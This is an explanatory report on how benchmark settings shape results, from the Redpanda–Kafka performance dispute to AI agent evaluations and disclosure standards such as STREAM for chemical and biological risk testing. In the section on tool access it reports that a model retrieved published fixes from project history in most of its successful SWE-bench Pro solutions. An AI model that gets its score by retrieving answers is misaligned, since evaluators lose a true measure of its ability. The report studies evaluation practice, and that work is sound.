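Redpanda is a message broker that works with Kafka's client software but is written in C++ and stores data differently. In May 2023 its maker, also called Redpanda, updated an earlier comparison in which it had claimed the broker was up to ten times faster than Kafka (Redpanda, 2023). Both systems had to handle 1 gigabyte of events per second. On one type of Amazon server, Redpanda needed three machines and Kafka needed nine, three of which managed the cluster. The slowest 0.1% of events took at least 24 milliseconds with Redpanda and 98 with Kafka. On another type of server, the figures were 29 and 589 milliseconds.

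Four days later Jack Vanlightly, an engineer at Confluent, which sells a Kafka cloud service, published tests in *Kafka vs Redpanda Performance* that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He ran each system on three machines of the first type and started from Redpanda's published benchmark code. Kafka kept up 1 gigabyte per second for 24 hours on that hardware, although Redpanda had reported that Kafka would need more machines to do so.

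One reason for the contradiction is a disagreement about how Kafka should protect data. When a program writes to a file, Linux usually keeps the data in memory for a while before putting it on disk, unless the program forces it to disk with a command called fsync. Kafka doesn't normally call fsync for each batch of events. It relies on the copies held by other servers, so events it has already confirmed could disappear if all the servers with copies lose power at the same moment. Redpanda confirms an event only after most of the servers holding a copy have forced it to disk.

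Redpanda forces every message to disk, so it set Kafka to do the same and stated this in its post. It argues that the comparison is fair only if both systems protect data equally well. Vanlightly replies that Kafka has its own way of recovering lost data, that few users force every write to disk, and that doing so slows Kafka down. Redpanda's approach compares how much a particular kind of protection slows each system, while Vanlightly's compares the products as customers usually run them. A bank that must not lose a confirmed payment might prefer Redpanda's comparison. Redpanda adds that the result doesn't depend on this setting. With forced writes turned off and two to three times the hardware, it still found Kafka's slowest responses to be three to eight times slower than Redpanda's.

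Vanlightly found other differences in the published code. For instance, Kafka ran on an older version of Java, and the two systems' clients saved their position in the stream on different schedules. The line that forced writes to disk was in Kafka's server configuration, so it affected every test, including those whose workload file didn't mention it. Someone who read only the description of the workload would have missed it.

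After correcting these points, Vanlightly changed Redpanda's workload in several ways.

| Change to the test | Result |
|---|---|
| 50 producers and 50 consumers instead of 4 of each, with encryption | Redpanda reached 850 MB/s, short of the 1,000 MB/s target |
| 100 producers using record keys, with a target of 500 MB/s | Kafka reached the target; Redpanda reached 330 MB/s |
| More than 12 hours at 1 GB/s | The 99th percentile of Redpanda's latency rose to 3.5 seconds; Kafka's latency improved |
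| Disks full enough for the system to start deleting old data | Redpanda's latency rose sharply; Kafka's didn't change |
| Consumers paused, then restarted while new data kept arriving | Kafka cleared the backlog; Redpanda didn't |

Most of these changes bring the test closer to ordinary use. The bank's payment feed would use record keys, because they keep each customer's payments in order. But keys also spread a producer's events over many partitions, so the events are sent in more, smaller batches, and Redpanda has to force many more small writes to disk. The bank would also run its system for much longer than 12 hours. Vanlightly traced the slowdown after 12 hours to the solid-state drives. Redpanda writes small pieces of data to many different files, and after a while the drives have to spend time moving old data to make room.

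Every streaming system also routinely deletes old events once it reaches a retention limit, to keep the disks from filling up. A short benchmark that starts with empty disks ends long before then, so it misses the effect of deletion on performance. Vanlightly discovered this effect after collecting most of the results, and advises testers to fill the disks before they start measuring.

Vanlightly works for a competitor and chose which changes to test, so the table, like Redpanda's original test, is not a random sample of workloads. But Vanlightly published the modified code with instructions, and reports that Redpanda had lower latency in some tests and did best at low throughput. Redpanda's own sizing guide also provides some evidence. According to Vanlightly, it recommends five larger servers with 240 processor cores in total for this workload, while the benchmark used three servers with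 72 cores in total.

Redpanda didn't hide the number of producers or the forced writes. But when people shorten the result to "Redpanda is ten times faster than Kafka", readers can't see that it depends on having four producers and nearly empty disks. A disclosure report would have kept those conditions on record, although someone still had to change them to find out how much they mattered.

### Sustainable throughput and where to measure it

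A test can also mislead by starting the clock too late, as in the example of Alice's 30-second wait. If a stream processor can handle 1 million payments per second and the test sends it 1.2 million, the error grows throughout the test. After one minute, 12 million payments are waiting, and a new one has to wait 12 seconds. After five minutes, the wait is one minute.

Karimov and colleagues built their benchmark to avoid this. They put a queue between the program that generates events and the system under test, and ran the two on separate machines. The generator stamped each event with its creation time, so any wait in the queue counted towards latency. They also measured throughput at the queue, because each system defines its internal statistics differently. When they deliberately overloaded Spark, latency measured from an event's entry into the system stayed stable, while latency measured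 from its creation kept growing. Spark had slowed its intake in response to the overload, which left more events waiting in the queue. They saw similar behaviour in Storm and Flink.

The choice of throughput metric may change how streaming systems compare. Lopez and colleagues let each system take in data as fast as it could and found Spark up to an order of magnitude slower than Storm and Flink. Karimov and colleagues later measured sustainable throughput and found Spark and Storm nearly equal, at 380,000 and 400,000 events per second on two machines. The workloads also differed, so the metric may not be the only reason for the different results.

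Flink handled 1.2 million events per second on two, four and eight machines. With four or more, the network was full, so the test no longer measured Flink's limit. Flink was three times as fast as Storm on two machines, but a reader who saw only the results for eight, 1.2 million for Flink and 990,000 for Storm, might conclude that it was about 20% faster. Karimov and colleagues report the network's speed and say that it was the limit, which lets readers avoid this mistake.

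The ranking also changed with the data. When all the events had the same key, Flink and Storm could use only one processing slot for them, however many machines they had. Flink's throughput fell to 480,000 events per second and Storm's to 200,000, while Spark came first with 530,000 on four machines.

Faulty software can also make latency look better than it is. Vanlightly found a bug in the OpenMessaging Benchmark, the open-source test program that both sides in the Redpanda dispute used. At the end of a test, the program collects latency records from the machines that sent and received the events. Each machine erased its record after sending a copy, so if the first attempt failed and the program retried, it received only the last few seconds of data. The slowest events often disappeared from the results. Vanlightly noticed only because some of the numbers looked strange in a statistical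 analysis.

Mahmoodian and Kunkel guard against inflated speeds by rejecting any configuration that leaves more than 5% of events undelivered when the producers stop sending. Of their 120 configurations, 14 failed this test and another seven failed basic checks on the measurements. The rejected configurations included the fastest, at 3,080 mebibytes per second. A group of five with large records and many clients had a median throughput of 2,743 mebibytes per second, well above the baseline, but a median of 32% of their events were still undelivered and their 99th-percentile latency was about 24 seconds.

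Which configuration wins depends on the limit on pending events. If at most 2% of events may be pending, the best configuration moves 2,625 mebibytes per second. At 5% a different one wins with 3,002, and at 10% a third wins with 3,080. Mahmoodian and Kunkel chose 5% as an illustration and didn't derive it from the needs of any application. They also set no limit on latency, and the winner at 5% has a 99th percentile latency of 5.9 seconds, which would be far too slow for a bank that wants to stop a fraudulent payment before it goes through.

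## Which settings change an AI evaluation score

Mahmoodian and Kunkel measured the effect of a Kafka setting by changing only that setting. Since 2025, several groups have run similar experiments on AI agents. Some settings changed the score by less than a point, others by more than 70 points. These measurements are a better guide to what evaluators should disclose than a list of everything that could matter.

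### Memory, time limits and providers

A coding agent needs a computer to install packages, compile programs and run tests. Evaluators usually give each attempt its own container, an isolated environment with a share of a server's memory and processor time. These containers are the part of an AI evaluation most like a streaming cluster, and a single setting in a configuration file can also change the result.

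Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, reports that Anthropic's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in its cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task. Container software has separate settings for the resources it reserves and the limit at which it kills the container, and Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount. If an agent's program briefly exceeded the limit, the software killed the container and the attempt counted as a failure, even if the agent was close to a correct answer. The leaderboard's hosting provider lets containers exceed their allocation temporarily, so the same agent could have continued there.

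Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from this strict one to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% under the strict setting to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit. Up to three times, the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times and no limit, the score rose by almost four percentage points while errors fell by only 1.6, so avoided crashes could explain less than half of the gain.

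Anthropic's explanation is that agents with plenty of memory can use methods that fail when memory is limited. On one statistics task, some models start by installing the standard Python data-science packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favours models that use memory sparingly, while a loose one favours models that make good use of memory-intensive tools.

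Across the full range, the score differed by six points, or about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks. On SWE-bench, where models fix real bugs in open-source software, five times the baseline memory added only 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises scepticism about any lead of less than three points until the evaluators have documented and matched their configurations. It leaves two of its own settings undocumented, the Claude model in its main experiment and the number of attempts per task.

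Time limits can also affect the score, because the evaluation software cuts off a slow attempt and counts it as a failure. Anything that slows the model down can therefore lower the score, including heavy traffic on the provider's servers. Anthropic has noticed that pass rates vary with the time of day but hasn't measured the effect. Terminal-Bench (2026) later corrected 28 tasks in version 2.1, eight of them because the resources were too small for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to choose resources that don't affect the score, and gave every task an eight-hour time limit.

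An outside evaluator's results also depend on the company that serves the model. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, tested several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied with the provider. The causes included rate limits and answers that the provider cut short. In one case the instruction on how hard to reason never reached the provider, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Epoch AI counted errors as wrong answers in this test instead of rerunning failed requests as it usually does, which exaggerates the differences. It also cites a figure from the developer MiniMax, whose model scored 23 points higher on a customer-service benchmark through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one.

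### Harness and tools

Changing the agent harness, which many papers call a scaffold, can have a much larger effect. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined four harnesses with four models on up to six benchmarks and ran every task four times. It matched the tasks, tool permissions and resource limits, but let each harness keep its own prompts, memory management and error recovery. The table gives average scores out of 100.

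| Harness | DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview, 45 coding tasks | MiniMax M3, the same coding tasks | MiniMax M3, 75 long planning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAgents | 31.1 | 31.1 | 24.0 |
| OpenCode | 32.2 | 62.8 | 21.0 |
| Pi CLI | 35.6 | 52.2 | 12.7 |
| Codex CLI | 36.1 | 30.6 | 87.0 |

DeepSeek's model beats MiniMax's on the coding tasks with Codex CLI, but MiniMax's scores almost twice as high as DeepSeek's with OpenCode. MiniMax's model gets its lowest coding score with Codex CLI but by far its highest planning score, which also beats GPT-5.5's in the same harness (76.0). Someone who read only one row could draw the wrong conclusion about which model is better.

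Some low scores come from attempts that produce nothing a grader can use. On another benchmark, MiniMax scored 36 with Codex CLI, but the attempts that finished properly, just over a third of them, averaged about 95. Other low scores are harder to explain. On a benchmark of multi-day workflows, Kimi K2.7 finished properly every time with Codex CLI but scored 12, against 70 with OpenCode. Zhang and colleagues checked whether the model was planning actions in its reasoning and then not taking them. This happened in 40.5% of attempts with Pi CLI, where the model also scored 12, but those attempts scored hardly worse than the others, so it can't be the main reason. Swapping whole harnesses doesn't show which part of a harness causes the low scores.

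*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found much smaller effects. It tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code on long AI research tasks with a shared harness, each developer's own harness and OpenCode. Across harnesses, each model's best score in three attempts differed by at most 0.035, presumably on a scale from 0 to 1, and the models' ranking stayed the same. The average of three attempts differed by up to 0.055.

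Stronger models may be less affected by an unsuitable harness. Epoch AI believes that the harness matters most for weaker models, but it cites differences of up to 11 points even for GPT-5, and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems. *Harness-Bench* (2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks and found mixed evidence. The share of tasks on which a model earned at least 80% of the credit varied less between harnesses for models with higher average scores (the correlation between average score and variation was −0.73), but the share on which it earned full credit did not (+0.16).

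Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting any data that stronger models would be less sensitive to the choice of harness, but the results didn't support this. Starace ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, three times per question. In the main analysis, the gap between the best and worst harness ranged from 4 points for GPT-5.5 on the easier questions to 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But Claude Opus 4.7 was more sensitive to the harness than the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6.

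Starace's figures also depend on how one scores attempts that crashed because of a software fault. The choice of harness changes Opus's score on the harder questions by 14 points if those attempts count as wrong answers, and by 28 if they are left out. One of the three harnesses also had different tools, including a different way of using the web, so the tools may explain some of the gap.

A model can score higher in its developer's own product than in a standard test harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, where it scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger difference on a test in which agents have to work out the goals of unfamiliar interactive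 environments. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a harness that let it carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Reasoning effort also differed between the two results, with maximum effort used for the lower score and high effort for the higher one, but it would be odd if the lower effort setting had produced the improvement.

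An agent's score also depends on what its tools can access. SWE-bench Pro takes its problems from real projects, and an agent can sometimes find the published fix online or in the project's history. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and its own coding models, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful solutions. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor made both changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate the drop, since its own model lost more than Anthropic's. When internet access is open, the score partly measures how well the model searches, which is useful only if readers know that the score includes it.

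### Tokens and attempts

The best evidence on inference budgets comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with one shared harness. They ran each task five times without feedback and five times telling the model after each submission whether it was correct. The models could submit repeatedly, and an attempt counted as a success if any submission was correct.

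McFadyen and colleagues compared each benchmark's usual token budget with a larger one, the first submission with the best result after resubmitting, and one long attempt with ten shorter ones that had the same combined budget. The ten attempts counted as a success if at least one succeeded. The gains below are in points, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Token budgets compared | More tokens | Repeated submissions | Ten short attempts instead of one long one |
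|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics, 12 tasks) | 1 million and 10 million | +11.7 | +6.4 | +2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge, 100 tasks) | 64,000 and 5 million | +11.9 | +17.3 | +18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (86 tasks) | 7.3 million and 10 million | +1.3 | +10.4 | +6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 tasks) | 16 million and 30 million | +0.3 | +14.4 | +2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations, 100 tasks) | 16,000 and 10 million | +0.3 | +14.2 | +28.3 |

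Coding scores do depend on the token budget, but they change little here because the usual budgets for coding are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarizes the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on the two coding benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

Feedback can matter as much as tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right and 9.3 when they didn't. Such feedback is realistic for code, which a user can run, but much less so for a difficult factual question, where no one is available who knows the answer. The scoring rule is also generous. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission in the attempts without feedback, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced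 it with a worse one.

A higher reasoning setting doesn't reliably raise the score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) reports 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks. In 21 of 36 comparisons between a lower and a higher setting, the higher one gave equal or lower accuracy. Many benchmark reports describe effort with words such as "high" or "max", but OpenAI doesn't publish the number of tokens behind its settings, so outsiders can't tell from those words how many tokens its models could use.

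### What a score costs

AISI's work on hacking shows how much a score can depend on the token budget. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best current models, the horizon is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. At an invented but plausible average price of $2 per million tokens, those budgets come to $5 and $100.

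Two evaluators could therefore publish "2 hours" and "14 hours" for the same model without either making a mistake. A bank that reads only the first figure would badly underestimate an attacker who is willing to spend $100. There is no obvious point on the curve to choose, because AISI found in earlier tests that every doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points to the success rate. On two simulated computer networks, AISI saw gains of up to 59% when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. The budget also affects how fast the field seems to be moving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

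Several leaderboards now publish cost beside the score. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against dollars and tokens. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots score against cost per task and connects each model's results at different reasoning levels. Snorkel AI (2026) publishes similar curves for the top models on its Senior SWE-Bench. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard gave less detail about each run's cost, according to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026).

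Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists each model's harness and its cost, tokens and time per task. In September 2026 Claude Opus 5 came first with 97.0% at $1.29 per task, and DeepSeek V4 Pro came second with 96.4% at $0.10. Claude Opus 5 solved three more of the 500 problems at about 13 times the price. Most buyers would want to see the price beside the score, much as they would with a TPC result.

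Higher cost doesn't always go with a higher score. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 and 62.7% at a cost of $26,000. Kapoor and colleagues report two agents with accuracies two points apart on a web-browsing benchmark. One cost $171 and the other $1,577, but they also differed in both model and harness. Prices also change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release, so a dollar figure needs a date, and a token count is a more durable record.

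### Prompts, answer extraction and graders

People have been trying to standardise the wording of questions for longer than any other setting. Kapoor and colleagues credit frameworks such as the LM Evaluation Harness, which Biderman and colleagues described in 2024, with standardising tests of plain language models. But when Epoch AI compared the GPQA-Diamond prompts in four popular libraries, including the Harness, it found that no two had the same wording and that the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1.

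Epoch AI then ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences weren't statistically significant. A single run of 198 questions with a score near 77% has a standard error of about three points, so the experiment couldn't have detected a small effect. Epoch AI thinks prompts typically matter little for modern reasoning models on simple tests like this one, but can matter a great deal for agents.

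In safety tests, the question format may matter more than the harness. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compared four configurations of six models on four safety benchmarks. According to Starace's summary, the harness had only a small effect when the evaluation format stayed the same. An evaluator who changes both together could easily mistakenly attribute to the harness a change in measured safety caused by the format.

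Answer extraction is the step in which software picks the final answer out of the model's output. Recent controlled experiments on it are hard to find, but Kapoor and colleagues found a case where it went wrong. AssistantBench's instructions were to return a blank answer if the agent couldn't find the information. The harness's instructions were to return an answer anyway and mark it "false" in a separate field. Some models then explained in the answer field why they were abstaining, and the grader counted the explanation as a wrong answer. This lowered accuracy, but Kapoor and colleagues don't measure the effect separately.

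Graders are easier to study, because an evaluator can score the same outputs twice. Zhang and colleagues did this, the second time giving credit only to attempts that had also finished properly. On the 45 coding tasks, MiniMax's score with DeepAgents dropped from 31.1 to 25.6, while its score with Codex CLI stayed at 30.6, putting Codex CLI ahead. The largest drop in the study was 17.4 points, for Kimi K2.7 with DeepAgents on the multi-day workflows.

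METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, replaced the grader. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed patches that had passed SWE-bench's automated tests, and METR found that many wouldn't be merged into the projects. The review covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than the models had been working towards, so the result is better evidence about what a pass means than about an error in the tests.

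Other graders are wrong. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a query in one database language while its tests expected the output of another. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions so that users can see how a correction affects old results. If the first number changes, evaluators have to run the agents again. If only the second changes, they can regrade the saved outputs, and if only the third changes, the old scores stand. This form of disclosure takes little effort, but it works only if people quote the whole version number.

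### Which settings matter most

The table ranks the settings by the largest effect in these experiments.

| Setting | Largest effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Agent harness | 74 points (MiniMax M3, planning tasks) | Several controlled comparisons, some with very small effects |
| Tokens and attempts | 28 points (HealthBench, ten attempts instead of one) | One large controlled study, with 12 to 100 tasks per benchmark |
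| Model provider and interface | 23 points (MiniMax, customer service) | The developer's own figure; Epoch AI confirms that providers differ |
| Internet access and project history | 21 points (Composer 2.5, SWE-bench Pro) | One company's test, with two changes at once |
| Scoring rule | 17 points (Kimi K2.7, multi-day workflows) | Same outputs scored twice; little on changing the grader itself |
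| Memory and processor limits | 6 points (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | One company's test; smaller effect on SWE-bench |
| Prompt wording and temperature | 6 points, not significant (GPQA-Diamond) | One model and 198 questions |

This order is rough because each figure is the most extreme result found, and the experimenters didn't all push their settings equally far. Anthropic's six-point difference, for example, is between a strict limit and no limit, and the spread over a more moderate range was just under two points. For comparison, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that single runs of an unchanged agent differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The effects of different settings can also add up. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page records a joint upgrade of the harness, environments and token limits in February 2026 that raised scores significantly, but nobody can tell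 how much of the gain came from each.

The harness and the inference budget are clearly the most important settings to report, because either one can change the score by more than the difference between two generations of models. Hardware matters mostly when scores are close, as they often are at the top of a leaderboard. The first seven models on Vals AI's list are within two points of each other, and Anthropic gained 1.54 points on SWE-bench from extra memory, which is most of that gap. Memory limits are also among the easiest settings to disclose, since they are already in a configuration file.

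The evidence is thinnest for answer extraction and safety evaluations. Nearly all of these experiments measure whether a model can do something. They don't show how much a memory limit or a larger token budget changes how often a model misbehaves, and there's no good reason to assume the ranking would be the same.

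## What AI evaluation reports disclose

The harness and the inference budget matter most to an agent's score, but readers often can't find even simpler settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) audited about 102,000 published results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They grouped the results into 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and checked whether each record included the temperature and the maximum number of tokens. For agents, they also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan (the steps the harness takes the model through) and the limits on each attempt.

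At least one of these fields was missing from 96.5% of the combinations. Temperature was missing from 93.9% and the token maximum from 95.6%. For agent benchmarks, the plan and the limits were always missing.

This test is less strict than the TPC's rules, which require disclosure of every changed setting. The audit doesn't cover hardware or random seeds, so a result could pass and still be impossible to repeat. A result that fails isn't necessarily misleading. Epoch AI, for example, found no significant effect when it varied the temperature and prompt on GPQA-Diamond.

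Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with outside evaluators on 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups had reported. The developers' records contained 0.0% of the basic fields, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6%.

For 98.2% of the pairs in the database, only one party has reported a score. Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from several organisations on the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. For example, one organisation reported a score of 84.7% for GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500, while another reported 98.9%.

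Some of these disagreements may come from errors in matching results across sources. Sources use different names for the same test, so software has to identify which results belong together. In a manual check of 200 model names and 200 benchmark names, the software was right for 98.3% of the models but only 77.4% of the benchmarks. Llama 3.2 scores 20.9% on a knowledge test in one source and 61.8% in another, the most striking example in the audit. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two sources may have tested different models.

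### Unpublished or not captured

Reuel and colleagues took their results from a shared database rather than reading the original report behind each one. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the database along with a standard file format. Some of its converters read the log files of three popular harnesses, others copy leaderboards, and volunteers add more. In May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results. Around 71% came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and 12% from Hugging Face, which hosts models and leaderboards.

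The audit therefore counts a setting as missing if it is not in the database, whether the source never published it or nobody copied it. If a paper gives its scores in a table and the temperature in an appendix, a program that copies only the table will leave out the temperature, and the audit will count an omission. The same could happen when a leaderboard explains its settings once, on a separate page. Batzner and colleagues describe what each leaderboard converter keeps, and the descriptions mention scores, prices and response times but no sampling settings.

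The problem is clearest in the figure for agents. Evaluators do publish limits. For example, AISI gave the token budgets for all five benchmarks in its study of inference compute. If the plan and limits are missing from every agent result in the database, the converters are probably not collecting them. In other cases there is nothing to collect. The LM Evaluation Harness scores some multiple-choice tests by checking which option the model assigns the highest probability. This involves no sampling, so the temperature has no effect.

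The disclosure rate also depends on the weighting. Batzner and colleagues gave each of the 31 formats in their database equal weight and found that, on average, 23% of records included the temperature and 27% included the company or platform that served the model. If every result counts equally instead, the platform is known for only about 1%, because a few very large sources have sparse records.

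The developers' score of exactly 0.0% is also somewhat suspicious. With 180 pairs and two basic fields, there were at least 360 entries to fill in, and filling in just one would have raised the score to 0.3%. Developers may have disclosed none of these settings, but the database could also be getting their scores from sources that omit them. One of its sources, the aggregator LLM Stats, supplies scores, prices and information on who reported each result, and the description of its converter doesn't mention temperature.

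Another of the audit's headline findings is an even weaker measure of what people publish. Reuel and colleagues score each benchmark's documentation against 28 fields, such as its purpose and known limitations, and find a median of 10.7%, or three fields. They take most of this information from Auto-BenchmarkCards, which uses a language model to extract documentation from papers and web pages and compile it into a card. Among the benchmarks with GPT-5 results, those with a card score 93% and the others 11%. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have a card, so the median benchmark has none. It may still be documented thoroughly in a paper that the system hasn't processed.

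The audit does establish that people who rely on these databases can't repeat most of the results in them, but finding out what evaluators publish requires reading the reports themselves. Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) did this for three models in *EvalCards*, searching technical reports, model cards, blog posts and code repositories. For Google's Gemini Flash 2.0, they couldn't establish the metric or the prompting method for any of 13 benchmark scores. OLMo 2, an open model, was better documented, but they often had to look up the metric in other papers. Its developers reported safety as a single average over six datasets, which could hide a very poor result on one of them. For Qwen3-4B-Base, they found no safety evaluation.

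### The STREAM standard

Companies test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and publish the results in model reports, also called system cards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for these reports after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups. A report earns one point for each criterion it fully satisfies, and half a point for each criterion where it meets only the required minimum.

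Suppose a company wants to know whether its model could help a beginner fix a failed virology experiment. It asks the model 100 open-ended questions, and a second model grades the answers.

**Threat relevance** has three criteria. The company must describe the threat, including who the attacker is, how they would cause harm and what the AI would contribute. It must explain whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability. Full credit here also requires the company to give its thresholds (for example, a score below that of science undergraduates would rule out expert-level help) and say whether it chose them before running the test. Finally, it must include a sample question and answer, with dangerous parts redacted if necessary.

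**Test construction and grading** has nine criteria. The company reports the number of questions and, if it used only some of them, how it chose those. It describes the answer format and scoring, including any departure from the method that the test's designers recommend. It explains who wrote the answer key and how they checked it. The other six criteria don't apply to multiple-choice tests. Three of them apply if people grade the answers, and cover who the graders were, how they worked and how often they agreed. The other three apply if a model does the grading, as in the example. They cover which model it was and any changes to it, its instructions, and whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automated grader.

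Elicitation, the effort to get a model to show what it can do, has three requirements. The company must state which version of the model it tested and whether that was the version it released. It must disclose which safeguards were active, because a model trained to refuse questions about viruses may score badly even though it could answer them. It must also describe its elicitation methods in enough detail. This last requirement covers most of the settings that affect capability scores, such as prompts, tools and token budgets.

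**Performance** also has three: representative statistics such as the mean and maximum, the uncertainty and number of runs, and results under alternative conditions.

**Baselines** has five items. Three apply if the company compares the model with people. It describes who they were and how it recruited them, gives their scores and any differences between their test and the model's, and explains how it elicited their performance. The other two apply if it has no human baseline, in which case it explains why and offers another comparison.

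**Interpretation** has five items, which apply once to the whole report. The company states its overall conclusion and the evidence for it, and says what results would have changed that conclusion. It also predicts how capable models will be in the near future, discloses how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and describes any notable disagreements among staff.

All the information has to be in the model report itself. A company that leaves out the human scores gets no credit for them, even if they appear in the benchmark's original paper. This rule is strict, but it spares readers a search like the one Dhar and colleagues had to make. Companies may withhold hazardous details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them.

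STREAM measures only how evaluations are reported, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. The standard also covers only benchmarks, not red-teaming, in which people try to get around a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps human volunteers.

### Three model reports

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who were part of the group that wrote STREAM, applied it to spring 2025 reports by OpenAI on o3, Anthropic on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually, two of the researchers scored each evaluation independently before all three settled disagreements. They also sent their judgements to the companies for comment.

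Each benchmark's score counts only the criteria that applied to it. OpenAI's report at least partially met 11 of 20 criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues also recorded the best score that any report achieved on each criterion. By that measure, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partially met, eight of them fully. (They don't explain why they count 23 criteria here instead of 28, but several are alternatives, such as those for human and automated graders.) A company could therefore have improved its report considerably by adopting its competitors' reporting practices. For example, all three companies used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled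 confidence intervals and only the other two gave human scores.

No report met the remaining seven criteria. None contained a sample benchmark question, full details of the elicitation, or a concrete account of what evidence would have changed the conclusion. The elicitation result matters most here because it supports the finding in Reuel and colleagues' audit but doesn't share that audit's weakness. Reed and colleagues read the reports directly, so a converter that failed to copy a setting can't explain the missing details.

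Their examples show how an omission can change a reader's impression. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. The test's designers recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and on that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI stated which format it used, but a reader would have needed to know that a harder one could show a difference between the two models. The designers published their recommendation after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have cited it.

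Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was better than those models but not whether that was worrying. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors Gemini because it took an easier version of the test than the experts did.

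Anthropic's report covered a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but printed none of them. Readers therefore couldn't tell whether the questions tested knowledge of facts anyone can look up or the planning a real attack would need.

These scores don't represent the whole industry, because the three reports were among the most detailed available and some companies published too little to assess. The reports also predate STREAM, so nobody was trying to comply with it. The authors thought that reporting was becoming more detailed over time, so newer reports may well score higher.

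### Other reporting schemes

Several other groups have proposed formats for reporting AI evaluation results. Some formats describe a benchmark, some a model and some a single run, so they include different settings.

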